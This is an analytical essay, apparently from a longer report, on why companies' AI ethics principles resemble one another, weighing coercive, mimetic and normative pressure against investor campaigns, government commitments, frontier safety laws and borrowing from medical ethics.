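Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered decoupling for a period in which outsiders increasingly demand that organisations account for themselves and follow their own policies. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, credit them with distinguishing two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, the classic kind, an organisation doesn't follow its policy. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the policy but the activity doesn't achieve its purpose.

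Suppose a company promises to test every recruitment model for bias. If managers skip the test when a deadline is close, that is policy-practice decoupling. If they always run the test, but on data that leaves out most of the people who will apply, the model may still reject good candidates unfairly. An auditor with a checklist would catch the skipped test but might not notice the flawed data. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes the same point about corporate social responsibility, where researchers need to study how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

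Organisations can also bring daily practice back into line with a stated policy, which is called recoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Edelman's research on American employment equity laws. After these laws passed, organisations changed their formal structures first and their practices later, though they also had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. The date of a study therefore matters, because a researcher who visited between those two stages would have reported decoupling.

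### How a policy spreads from one firm to another

Political scientists study a related process, policy diffusion, in which one adopter's choice affects whether others adopt. They usually distinguish four mechanisms. In learning, a government or company sees how a policy worked elsewhere and adopts it for its results. In competition, it adopts the policy to avoid losing business to those that already have. In emulation, it copies others because the policy has come to seem proper or modern. In coercion, someone with power over it pressures it to adopt.

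Coercion closely matches coercive isomorphism, and emulation covers much of mimetic and normative isomorphism. Learning has no real counterpart among DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, and it implies something different about practice. A company that publishes a fairness principle because a competitor's bias tests prevented costly mistakes will presumably want the tests too.

A practice can spread widely without making organisations alike, because each adopter may alter it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson treat isomorphism, or similarity between organisations, as one possible result of diffusion, and complain that many researchers have treated it as the cause.

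Researchers often study diffusion with a hazard model, which estimates how likely an organisation is to adopt in a given period if it hasn't done so already. A simple version for AI principles would be:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a·Lᵢ(t) + b·Pᵢ(t) + c·Tᵢ(t))

Here i stands for a firm and t for a period, such as a quarter. The hazard, hᵢ(t), is roughly the chance that firm i publishes its first principles in that period. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the chance for a firm whose L, P and T are all zero, and it can change over time. Lᵢ(t) is the firm's legal exposure, for example the share of its sales in places with AI laws or serious proposals for them. Pᵢ(t) is the share of its peers that had published principles by the start of the period. Tᵢ(t) measures its professional ties, for example the share of its senior AI staff who previously worked for a company with principles. The weights a, b and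 c measure how strongly each factor matters, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose, using invented figures, that b is 1.5 and the share of peers with principles rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The hazard then rises by a factor of exp(1.5 × 0.4), or about 1.8, so a firm that had a 2 per cent chance of publishing in a quarter now has a chance of about 3.6 per cent. The three weights correspond roughly to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure. The model covers only when a firm publishes, so a researcher would need separate data on what the text contains and what the firm does afterwards.

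### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since neighbouring peoples might have borrowed a custom or inherited it from common ancestors. The risk that borrowing can look like independent invention became known as Galton's problem. Researchers on diffusion also face the reverse problem, because independent responses to a common cause can look like influence.

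A hypothetical group of a hundred companies that ignore one another could easily produce that illusion. In each of the first four quarters, every company without principles has a 2 per cent chance of publishing some. Then a scandal about biased software makes the news, and the chance rises to 15 per cent for the next four quarters. The share of companies that have principles at the start of each quarter stays below 6 per cent for the first four quarters, then climbs from 8 to 43 per cent over the last four. A researcher who assumed a constant baseline would see companies publishing far more often when more of their peers already had, and would wrongly infer a strong peer effect.

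Letting the baseline vary by quarter accounts for the scandal. But if every company has the same peers, the peer share also varies only by quarter, and the model can't separate its effect from the baseline. Researchers need companies whose peers differ and published at different times. Even then, linked companies tend to be similar, so two may publish around the same time because they sell the same risky product. Borrowed wording is better evidence, because two companies with the same problem may both write about bias but are unlikely to independently choose the same odd phrase.

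### Early and late adopters

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published the classic study of how motives change as a policy spreads, also in 1983. They examined when American cities replaced political patronage in hiring with civil service procedures between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the procedures quickly in states that required them and gradually elsewhere. City characteristics, such as size and the make-up of the population, predicted early adoption but not later adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters had responded to their own problems, while later ones adopted because people had come to regard civil service procedures as part of any properly run city.

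Unrecorded obstacles could also explain why cities' recorded characteristics predicted adoption less well over time. A city that seemed likely to adopt reform in 1890 but still hadn't by 1920 probably faced such an obstacle, such as a strong party machine. As these cities made up more of those yet to adopt, the recorded characteristics would have predicted less even if no city cared about appearances. Tolbert and Zucker's account remains plausible, but this decline alone doesn't prove it.

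The cities' adoption dates also don't show how they hired people afterwards. A city that adopted late only to look modern may still have ended up with real examinations for its clerks. The study gives a reason to analyse companies that adopted AI principles from 2016 to 2018 separately from those that followed, since pooling them could hide a change of motive.

### Rival explanations and what each predicts

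One rival explanation is that companies face a shared problem. Another, from economics, is herd behaviour, in which each company sensibly follows the crowd even though the crowd knows very little. For example, imagine that each company has private evidence about whether publishing principles is worthwhile, and that this evidence is right two times out of three. If the first two companies publish, a third can infer that both had favourable evidence. Even if its own evidence is unfavourable, two signs outweigh one, so it publishes too, and so does every company after it. A hundred published lists could then rest on the judgement of two firms. A herd can reverse quickly when good new evidence appears, because the followers were only guessing at the facts. Convergence through mimetic isomorphism tends to persist, because the practice has become a mark of respectability.

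Strategic cooperation is another rival explanation. One company's accident can damage its whole industry's reputation, which gives competitors a reason to agree on common standards. But each would prefer to enjoy the improved reputation and leave the expense to the others, so the agreement needs a way to detect and penalise free riders. Companies trying to forestall regulation aim more narrowly to weaken the case for a law or influence its content. Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, as car makers do when they influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car.

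| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Response to a new law | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive isomorphism | Soon after a legal, investor or customer demand, among the firms exposed to it | Close to the terms of the demand | Exposed firms revise their texts quickly | Changes most where someone checks |
| Mimetic isomorphism | After prestigious or successful peers | Phrases and structure borrowed from those peers | Firms wait to see how the leaders respond | Varies, since a borrowed text carries little know-how |
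| Normative isomorphism | After firms hire specialists with similar training | The profession's vocabulary, even across industries | Specialists interpret it in similar ways | Similar methods where specialists have authority |
| Shared problem | After firms start using the technology or run into trouble with it | Same topics in different words | Little change if firms already do the work | Changes where the problem occurs |
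| Herd behaviour | A few early movers, then a rush | Close to the early movers' texts | Quick reversal if it shows that they misjudged | Little investigation by the followers |
| Strategic cooperation | Many firms together, often through an association | A common text | A joint response | Depends on monitoring and penalties |
| Forestalling regulation | While a law is under discussion | Broad promises and a case for self-regulation | Effort fades if the bill fails | Enough to persuade legislators |

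None of the explanations in the table predicts that practice will stay exactly the same. Several may hold at once, or different ones may hold for different companies. Timing and wording are the easiest columns to check from public documents, and together they distinguish some of the explanations fairly well. If companies all published their principles within a month of an association's meeting, in nearly the same words, a shared problem would be a poor explanation.

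### Two tests outside AI

*Institutional pressures and ESG disclosure similarity* (Cannizzaro, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) tested the three pressures on another kind of voluntary corporate text, the letter to shareholders. The researchers collected 156 letters from the 2022 financial year, written by the heads of companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European firms. They left out banks and insurers, and coded each letter for 18 environmental, social and governance topics, such as climate, employee diversity and human rights. Climate appeared in 63 per cent of the letters, but human rights appeared in only six of the 156.

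Cannizzaro's team measured how similar two companies were by how far their letters covered the same topics. They measured coercive pressure by whether both companies were inside the EU or both outside it, normative pressure by whether both had headquarters in the same cultural cluster of countries, and mimetic pressure by whether both belonged to the same industry. Missing data reduced the sample to 136 companies, or 9,180 pairs. Each company appears in 135 of those pairs, so an ordinary regression would overstate the amount of independent evidence. The team therefore compared their results with those from 2,000 random reshufflings of the companies' characteristics.

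Only the cultural measure of normative pressure was significantly associated with similar disclosure (p = 0.0045). EU membership (p = 0.28) and industry (p = 0.34) were far from significant. But the cultural association was very weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.047 on a scale where 1 would be a very strong link. Even with controls for company size, market value, board structure and ESG performance, the whole model explained less than 0.4 per cent of the variation in similarity between letters.

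The measures also match the theory only loosely. DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure came from professions, universities and professional networks, whereas cultural clusters group countries by history, language, religion and economy. Two German companies may share lawyers, auditors, investors and national laws as well as values, so the one significant result could partly reflect coercive and mimetic pressure. Cannizzaro and colleagues say that a shared language or rhetorical style might explain part of the result. Some of their classifications are odd. They list Tenaris, a steel-pipe maker in an Italian-Argentine group, as Germanic, presumably because it has its seat in Luxembourg.

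EU membership is also a poor measure of coercion. Two companies outside the EU count as facing the same legal pressure, even if one is British and the other Swiss and their governments write separate laws. Many non-EU companies also have to follow EU rules when they sell there. And EU disclosure law did not prescribe the content of shareholder letters, so it is unsurprising that the letters show little trace of it.

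Industry, used to measure imitation, is perhaps the weakest of the three measures. Companies in one industry face similar problems and rules, so if their letters had matched, copying would have been only one possible reason. Companies may also copy admired firms in other industries. With letters from a single year, nobody can tell who wrote first. The study is therefore weak evidence that culture affects what companies choose to mention, and provides little evidence on whether coercion or copying matters. A similar study of AI principles would do better to record which laws apply to each company, who drafted its text and which earlier documents the drafters had read.

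In a 2000 study of the chemical industry, Andrew King and Michael Lenox looked at conduct instead of text. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies faced public hostility and the prospect of stricter laws. Their trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to take part. Members signed up to the same principles and codes of practice, which covered subjects such as pollution, plant safety, transport and communication with neighbours. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

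King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that factories had to report to the American government, weighted by toxicity. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

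This is much stronger evidence on practice than any comparison of texts, since it rests on physical emissions and includes companies that never joined. But it doesn't show which of the two kinds of decoupling occurred. Members may have neglected the codes, or they may have followed them and found that paperwork and meetings did little to reduce emissions. Companies also entered the programme through membership of the association, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the statistics didn't capture. Toxic releases are a poor guide to whether members improved their emergency planning or made transport safer. Even so, companies that adopted common principles under public pressure made slower progress than non-members on one of the things the principles were supposed to improve. AI principles have no equally good public measure, since no government collects yearly figures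 on unfair decisions from every company that uses AI.

### How far similar texts should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks a group of companies is equally likely to have adopted its principles symbolically or sincerely. The reader estimates that similar texts are 90 per cent likely if adoption was symbolic, because companies that only want approval will copy texts that already have it. The reader's estimate is 80 per cent if adoption was sincere, because the companies face the same problems and hire from the same professions.

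In a hypothetical set of 200 such groups, 100 are symbolic and 100 are sincere. Ninety of the symbolic groups and 80 of the sincere ones publish similar texts. Of the 170 groups with similar texts, 90 are symbolic, or about 53 per cent. Seeing the similarity therefore raises the probability that a group is symbolic by about three percentage points, from 50 per cent.

The result depends on those assumed figures, of which the 80 per cent is the most open to dispute. Someone might object that sincere companies would write about their own products in their own words, and lower the figure to 40 per cent. The same calculation then gives 90 out of 130, or 69 per cent. The objection has some force when companies share whole sentences, but much less when they share only headings such as fairness and privacy, which are mostly what the mapping surveys counted.

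Nor should every company be counted as fresh evidence, because the companies' texts may not be independent, which is Galton's problem. If ten texts each favoured the symbolic explanation by 9 to 8, multiplying those odds would raise its probability to 76 per cent, but the multiplication assumes that the texts are independent.

Evidence about practice can change the reader's estimate much more. Suppose a group's internal records show that managers delayed a product because it failed a fairness test, and that such records would be found in 40 per cent of sincere groups and 10 per cent of symbolic ones. Of the 170 groups with similar texts, 32 sincere and 9 symbolic ones would have such records, so the probability that the group adopted its principles sincerely would rise from 47 to 78 per cent.

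## Have laws, governments and investors pushed companies towards the same text?

Testing for coercive pressure requires a fixed list of companies, the dates they published principles, and a record of who had asked them to. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on social and environmental goals, has come closest to collecting all three. It has checked which technology companies publish AI principles since 2020, and since 2022 it has convened a coalition of investors that asks companies without principles to write some. Its figures, unlike those of the mapping surveys, include companies that have published nothing.

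The figures suggest that investors got some companies to publish principles sooner, but the best-known lists are several years older than the coalition. Governments had little influence on those first lists. They have had much more influence on frontier safety frameworks, although companies wrote the first of those too.

### Counting the companies

The Alliance usually reports 33 companies in 2021, 52 in September 2023, 71 in September 2024 and 77 in January 2026, though the underlying counts are messier.

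| Results published | Companies checked | With public AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 14 |
| December 2021 | 150 | 20, later given as 33 |
| March 2023 | 200 | 44 |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 |
| September 2024 | 200 | 71 |
| January 2026 | 200 | 77 |

When the coalition launched in September 2022, AIwire (2022) still gave the starting point as 20 companies out of 150. A year later, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) gave it as 33. The report doesn't explain the change, but it lists all 52 companies that had principles by then and the year each adopted them. It dates 21 of them to 2020 or earlier and 14 to 2021. The December 2021 count therefore seems to have missed nearly every company that adopted principles that year, perhaps because the research closed too early.

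Some of the dates are probably too late. The Alliance dates IBM's principles to 2018, but IBM had published a list in January 2017. It dates Intel's to 2021, but Jobin's team had found two relevant Intel documents by April 2019. The researchers may have dated each company's current document rather than its first.

The sample also grew from 150 companies to 200 between the first two figures in the usual series. Of the 19 companies in the increase that the Alliance reports for this period, five (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic) already had principles when they were added to the sample. The other 14 were new publishers among the original 150, where the number with principles rose from 33 to 47.

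Another mismatch appears at the end of the series. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, which gives the January 2026 results, names nine companies that published principles for the first time in 2025. Added to the 71 companies counted in 2024, they make 80, not 77. A stricter rule may explain the difference. According to the research guidance on Wikirate, which hosts the benchmark's data, a company must now have written its own principles, and a passage in an annual or sustainability report no longer counts. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) shows that only 66 of the 71 companies had written their own in 2024.

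The total shows that principles are becoming more common, but not whether companies are adopting them faster or slower. That depends on how many of the companies still without principles publish them each year, as in the hazard model described earlier. In the year to September 2023, 14 of 117 such companies in the original sample did so, or 12.0 per cent. Over the following year, 19 of 148 did, or 12.8 per cent. That left 129, of which nine published principles in 2025, or 7.0 per cent. (If the stricter rule had applied in 2024, 134 companies would have been left and the rate would have been 6.7 per cent.) The rate therefore held at around one company in eight for two years and then nearly halved.

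Adoption slowed even though peer pressure and legal pressure were both supposed to be growing in that time. The remaining companies may be harder to persuade, like the cities that still hired through patronage in 1920. Several makers of chips and network equipment have told investors that AI ethics hardly concerns them. The political climate also changed. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) warned that regulatory rollbacks in the United States and the European Union were easing the pressure on large firms. One year of slower adoption is too little evidence to separate these explanations.

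### What the investors can claim

The coalition began with about 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion and had grown to 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion by November 2025. Small groups of members write to a company and ask for a meeting. In the first phase, they asked how the company used AI, how it dealt with the ethical questions, who was responsible, and whether it was considering a public commitment. This coercion is fairly gentle, and the coalition's list of future steps still includes shareholder resolutions and publicly naming companies that don't respond, though its 2025 report did include a table of who had responded.

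The coalition's main claim is that 19 of the 44 companies approached in the first phase published their first principles during that phase. It repeated the claim in its winning entry for a 2025 award from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI, 2025). But the figure is inconsistent with the coalition's own records. All 44 companies came from the original 150, which excludes the five newcomers, so at most 14 of the 44 can have published their first principles in that period.

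Even 14 is probably too high. The Alliance dates the principles of 17 companies to 2022 or 2023, but six of those companies (Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Panasonic, Xiaomi and Yandex) don't appear in its 2025 list of every company that investors tried to engage. If that list is complete, the investors can take credit for at most 11 of 44, or a quarter. Cisco is a borderline case because it took part in the coalition's launch event before publishing its principles.

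A quarter could still be impressive if companies the investors didn't contact rarely published. The Alliance doesn't make this comparison, but its lists allow a rough one for 2025. The list of targets contains 77 names (76 in the text), of which 30 already had principles in September 2023. That left 47 targets and 101 other companies without principles. Another 19 companies published over the next year, but the Alliance has not said which, so the numbers for each group in September 2024 can only be given as ranges.

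- If none of the 19 was a target, 47 targets and 82 other companies still had no principles.
- If all 19 were targets, the numbers were 28 and 101.

Six of the nine companies that first published in 2025 were among the investors' targets: Analog Devices, HCL, Logitech, MTN, ServiceNow and Tele2. The other three were Digital Realty Trust, e& and Kyocera. Between 13 per cent (6 of 47) and 21 per cent (6 of 28) of targets published, against 3 to 4 per cent of the rest, so targets were at least three times as likely to publish. With only nine publishers, luck could play a part, but if targeting made no difference, six or more of the nine would be targets no more than about 6 per cent of the time.

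The association is real, but several things other than investor pressure could explain it. The investors chose which companies to approach, and they own shares mostly in large, well-known firms, which face more questions about AI from reporters, customers and regulators. ChatGPT appeared two months after the coalition's launch and gave every technology company a reason to comment on AI. Some of the companies approached may already have had a draft ready when the letter arrived.

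Companies that weren't targets also came under some pressure. After the 2021 benchmark, the Alliance wrote to all 130 companies that it believed had no principles. In its *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), the coalition announced plans to contact all 200, although its later list of targets is much shorter. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) describes how other asset owners and managers have begun to include AI in their voting policies and in what they expect of companies. If this wider pressure worked, comparing targets with other companies would understate the total effect of investors.

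Individual cases show how loose the connection is. Analog Devices published principles in 2025 without having answered either the investors or the Alliance's researchers. MTN, a South African telecoms company, answered the researchers but not the investors. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Uber all responded to the investors, but none had public principles by January 2026. Nintendo also had constructive talks with the investors. It has no AI policy, but it has publicly chosen to avoid generative AI in designing its games, a more definite restriction than most published principles contain.

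The most direct evidence of influence is that some companies told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or sped up their decision to publish. That is plausible, and a comparison of rates could not have shown it. But the Alliance doesn't name the companies or say how many there were, and it convenes the coalition whose success it is measuring. Companies that want good relations with their shareholders also have a reason to tell them that their letter mattered. The coalition could have had much better evidence with little extra effort by drawing lots in 2022 to decide which companies its members would approach first.

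The investors started too late to explain the original convergence. Of the 52 companies with principles in September 2023, 35 had adopted them before 2022, including Microsoft, Google and IBM. The largest companies have also been the least responsive. Of the world's five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively with the coalition, while Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge its messages.

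### What came with the principles

In its second phase, which began in 2024, the coalition asked companies to go beyond a list of values and explain who governs their AI, how they apply their principles, and how they assess the effects on people's rights. The guide its members used in meetings says an AI policy should refer to principles such as accountability, transparency, human intervention and explainability, so an investor using it asks every company for roughly the same vocabulary.

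The same guide calls for a policy tailored to the company's business, and the benchmark now gives no credit for principles taken from someone else. So companies that want a good score have a reason to cover the standard headings in their own words. Someone who later counts the headings could easily take the result for independent agreement.

Companies also began to disclose more about how they manage AI. The Alliance found an AI ethics committee or similar body at 19 companies in 2023 and 41 in 2024, a rise from 37 to 58 per cent of the companies with principles. The number that explained how they put their principles into effect rose from eight to 29. Both counts rely on what companies disclose, and the Alliance says more research is needed to tell effective committees from those that exist only on paper.

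As more companies published principles, the share that mentioned human rights fell from 60 per cent in 2023 (31 of 52 sets) to 53 per cent in 2024 (38 of 71). If no company changed its earlier text, only seven of the 19 new sets included human rights, even though the investors had asked for this from the beginning. The share was still 53 per cent in the January 2026 results (41 of 77). Investors seem to have had more success in getting companies to publish principles than in deciding what those principles contained.

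A human rights impact assessment studies how a product or activity affects people's rights, and it takes far more work than a list of values. The Alliance credited six companies with assessments covering AI in 2023 and 16 in 2024. In January 2026 it found that none of the 200 companies had shown evidence of a comprehensive assessment of the AI systems it develops, buys or uses. The number fell because the Alliance had tightened its criteria. It says only one published study comes close to meeting them, an assessment Microsoft commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement. Microsoft agreed to it after a group of shareholders objected to its contracts with government agencies, so in this case investors got something more substantial than principles.

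Only 24 companies in the 2026 results explain how they govern AI internally. This figure is not directly comparable with the 41 committees of 2024, because the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) requires a company to disclose its "AI governance mechanisms", and a company can have a committee without saying much about how it works.

### What governments have asked for

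The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The later texts in the table below are narrower, and more of them are binding.

| Text | What it asks companies to publish or do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | Explain what their systems can and can't do, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms a way to challenge the result | None |
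| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test new frontier models, report publicly on each major release, and mark AI-generated audio and images | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a frontier safety framework | None |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Document high-risk systems and keep them under human oversight; publish a summary of the data used to train general-purpose models | Binding, with fines |
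| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, July 2025 | Write a safety framework for the most capable models and give it to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but offers a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework; report serious safety incidents | Binding, with civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
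| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Similar duties, with an audit by an independent third party | Binding |

No text in the table requires a company to publish a general list of values. The EU's AI Act, for example, can require a lender to check its training data for bias, but doesn't require the lender to say it believes in fairness. Where governments have influenced the older kind of principles, they have done so by setting an example or through the prospect of a law.

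The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They clearly overlap with Microsoft's six, which came first. Seven companies in the Alliance's list (Microsoft, Alphabet, Deutsche Telekom, IBM, SAP, Sony and Telefónica) had principles by the end of 2018. The other 45 adopted theirs in 2019 or later, so the OECD's text could have influenced most of them. According to the OECD (2024), the text had 47 adherents by 2024, but it is not legally binding (*OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*).

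Government texts clearly influenced four companies, which adopted them as their own principles. The Alliance's 2023 list shows that Ericsson, Orange and Telenor use the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and that Telstra uses the Australian government's principles. All four companies' principles date from 2019. Neither text had legal force, so the companies chose to use them, perhaps to please a regulator or because it was less work than writing their own.

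Of the eleven companies in the list that adopted principles in 2019, eight are telecoms operators and a ninth, Ericsson, sells equipment to them. Seven of the eleven are European. Coercive pressure is a plausible explanation, because telecoms operators depend on governments for licences and radio spectrum. The operators may also have influenced one another, since they belong to the same trade associations, buy from the same suppliers and recruit from each other. The dates alone aren't enough to separate these influences from government pressure.

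Legal pressure is a harder explanation to support for 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Fourteen companies on the list adopted principles that year, more than in any other, but only Capgemini and NXP were European. Six were American and six Asian, including the Korean and Japanese telecom operators SK Telecom, KDDI and NTT, which do most of their business at home. Many European companies had already adopted principles by then, which may partly explain the pattern. Still, anyone who argues that Brussels drove the 2021 adoptions has to explain why so many were in East Asia.

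Some borrowing shows up in the vocabulary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, organises its voluntary guidance on AI risk under the verbs govern, map, measure and manage. Alphabet used the same four verbs to structure the risk framework in its February 2025 progress report. Two organisations are unlikely to choose the same four verbs independently, though either could think of "fairness" on its own. The Alliance reports that many other US companies are adopting the NIST guidance.

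A company's principles can be influenced after they are first published. SAP, for example, first adopted principles in 2018, and the coalition now describes them as aligned with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. A survey that recorded only SAP's first list would miss this.

In the January 2026 results, only 38 of the 200 companies had committed to follow any regional or international framework on AI, about half the number that had principles.

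### Promises made together

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more, including IBM, joined in September. All fifteen signed the same text, so their commitments to outside testing, for example, don't count as fifteen independent decisions.

The commitments are voluntary, but the government called them a first step towards binding obligations. Its announcement of the second group of companies, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action". DiMaggio and Powell's definition of coercion includes informal pressure of this kind. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation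 covered substantially the same issues.

The terms were not very demanding at first. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they covered no product available on the day of signing. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the models listed as excluded. For later models, companies committed to specific actions, such as publishing a report on the safety tests they had run, the results of adversarial testing, and the model's effects on fairness and bias. Readers can check whether such a report exists, while most of the 2018 principles offer nothing as easy to check.

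The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, "unless they have already done so", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Some already had, so the governments were asking the rest of the industry to do what its leaders were already doing.

Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) classifies the commitments as an unenacted proposal by a private-sector company.

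### When companies write first

Some places now legally require frontier safety frameworks, which mostly began with companies and were later adopted by governments. A few developers published frameworks in 2023. Governments spread the idea at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the EU included it in its code of practice in July 2025. California made frameworks compulsory that September, in a law that, as Brookings observed, largely codifies what leading companies already claimed to do. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025, which became law in December, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

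The companies' influence on the OECD is harder to trace. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and other groups did the preparatory work for its Recommendation in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Google, Microsoft and IBM had all published lists before the first meeting, so the industry experts could draw on them, but the final wording doesn't show who proposed which principle. The ideas were also common among academics by then.

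Frontier developers closely resemble Meyer and Rowan's car makers, which influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car. When a company's existing practices become law, it has little to change, but its smaller competitors have to catch up. Similar frameworks published after 2025 are therefore difficult to interpret. A late adopter in California plainly faces coercive pressure, but the form it has to adopt came from its rivals.

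The laws do add requirements that companies had not offered to meet, such as New York's deadline for reporting incidents and the outside audit in Illinois. Their penalties also make it riskier for a company to quietly rewrite or ignore its framework than it was when frameworks were voluntary. The AI Act applies even to companies that refuse to sign the EU's code, as Meta did in 2025.

Europe may also show whether law can produce the human rights assessments that investors have been requesting from technology companies since 2024. By January 2026, their requests had not produced a single comprehensive example. When the Alliance published its 2024 figures, the AI Act was due to require similar assessments, called fundamental rights impact assessments, for some high-risk systems from 2026. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on certain companies that use AI, such as banks and insurers.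 Many of the Alliance's 200 companies may therefore never have to carry out an assessment, but their customers will, and will need information from them to do it.

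## Do companies copy one another or draw on the same experts?

The best-known AI principles appeared before investors or governments asked companies for any, so those requests can't explain why the first lists were alike. Companies may have copied one another or consulted the same experts. If they copied, later texts should reuse the structure and phrases of earlier ones. If they consulted the same experts, the same authors and advisers should turn up in several places.

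No published study appears to have measured how much wording companies take from one another's AI texts. The mapping surveys counted topics, and the newer comparisons of frontier safety frameworks count or score the frameworks' elements. A direct test would search each company's text for strings of, say, eight words that occur in an earlier company's text but in none of the academic or government documents that both could have read. The evidence so far consists of dates, acknowledgements, careers and a few telling phrases.

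Publication dates are little help in telling whether companies copied one another's early lists, because a company drafting its principles in 2018 had plenty of examples besides its competitors' lists. Alongside companies' own principles, the collection by Zeng and colleagues includes three sets from 2017 that no single company wrote: the Asilomar principles from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a list from the technology trade association ITI, and one from Japan's communications ministry.

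### From medical ethics to telecoms companies

The best-documented path from experts to corporate AI principles starts in medicine. Medical ethicists have long used four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and treating people justly. Under this approach, called principlism, none of the four automatically outranks the others, so doctors and ethics committees work out what each one requires in a particular case and balance them.

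Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls applied medicine's four principles to AI in a 2019 paper. The philosopher Ravit Dotan summarises their method in a report by Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2022). Floridi and Cowls picked six prominent documents, each no more than three years old and from a reputable body of at least national scope. They sorted the contents under the four principles and added a fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is accountable for it.

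With categories this broad, the good fit is weak evidence that the drafters had medicine in mind. There is better evidence in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), which reports that the OECD and the European Commission's expert group on AI both endorsed an earlier version of the finding, published by Floridi and other colleagues in 2018. The Commission's group then proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group probably didn't arrive at "explicability" independently, because the word is so rare.

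The telecoms companies Ericsson, Orange and Telenor adopted the group's guidelines, so none of them needed to copy a competitor. The ideas in the guidelines can be traced back through a government committee and a few academics to hospital ethics.

Some of the same people worked on several of these efforts. Floridi and Francesca Rossi both sat on the Commission's expert group. Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, also co-wrote the 2018 paper and represented IBM on the board of the Partnership on AI. Raja Chatila, another co-author and member of the group, chaired the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. A fourth co-author, Effy Vayena, was one of the three researchers who wrote Jobin's survey.

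These ties show that ideas could have passed between the organizations, but not in which direction. IBM had already published two lists before the Commission's group finished its guidelines in 2019, so Rossi could have taken IBM's ideas to the group as easily as the group's ideas back to IBM. The OECD's expert panel also had members from industry. Someone would have to compare the membership lists name by name to find out how many people sat on several of these bodies.

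Dotan adds that the people who wrote the documents are probably a fairly homogeneous group. If so, their agreement is poor evidence that everyone AI affects would agree.

### Mittelstadt's objection, and some replies

Mittelstadt accepts that the principles resemble those of medical ethics but doubts that they will work as well for AI. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and the people who build a system, buy it and are subject to its decisions may want different things.

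Medicine also has a long professional history, in which abuses led to specific rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other American abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable record of what a good developer does.

Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents help hospitals turn principles into decisions about patients. Mittelstadt found no similarly proven methods in AI companies. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways, and expects the conflicts to surface only when developers try to apply the concepts. Enforcement is also weak, because the IEEE and the computing society ACM can at most expel members, who can carry on working, whereas a doctor can lose the licence to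 practise.

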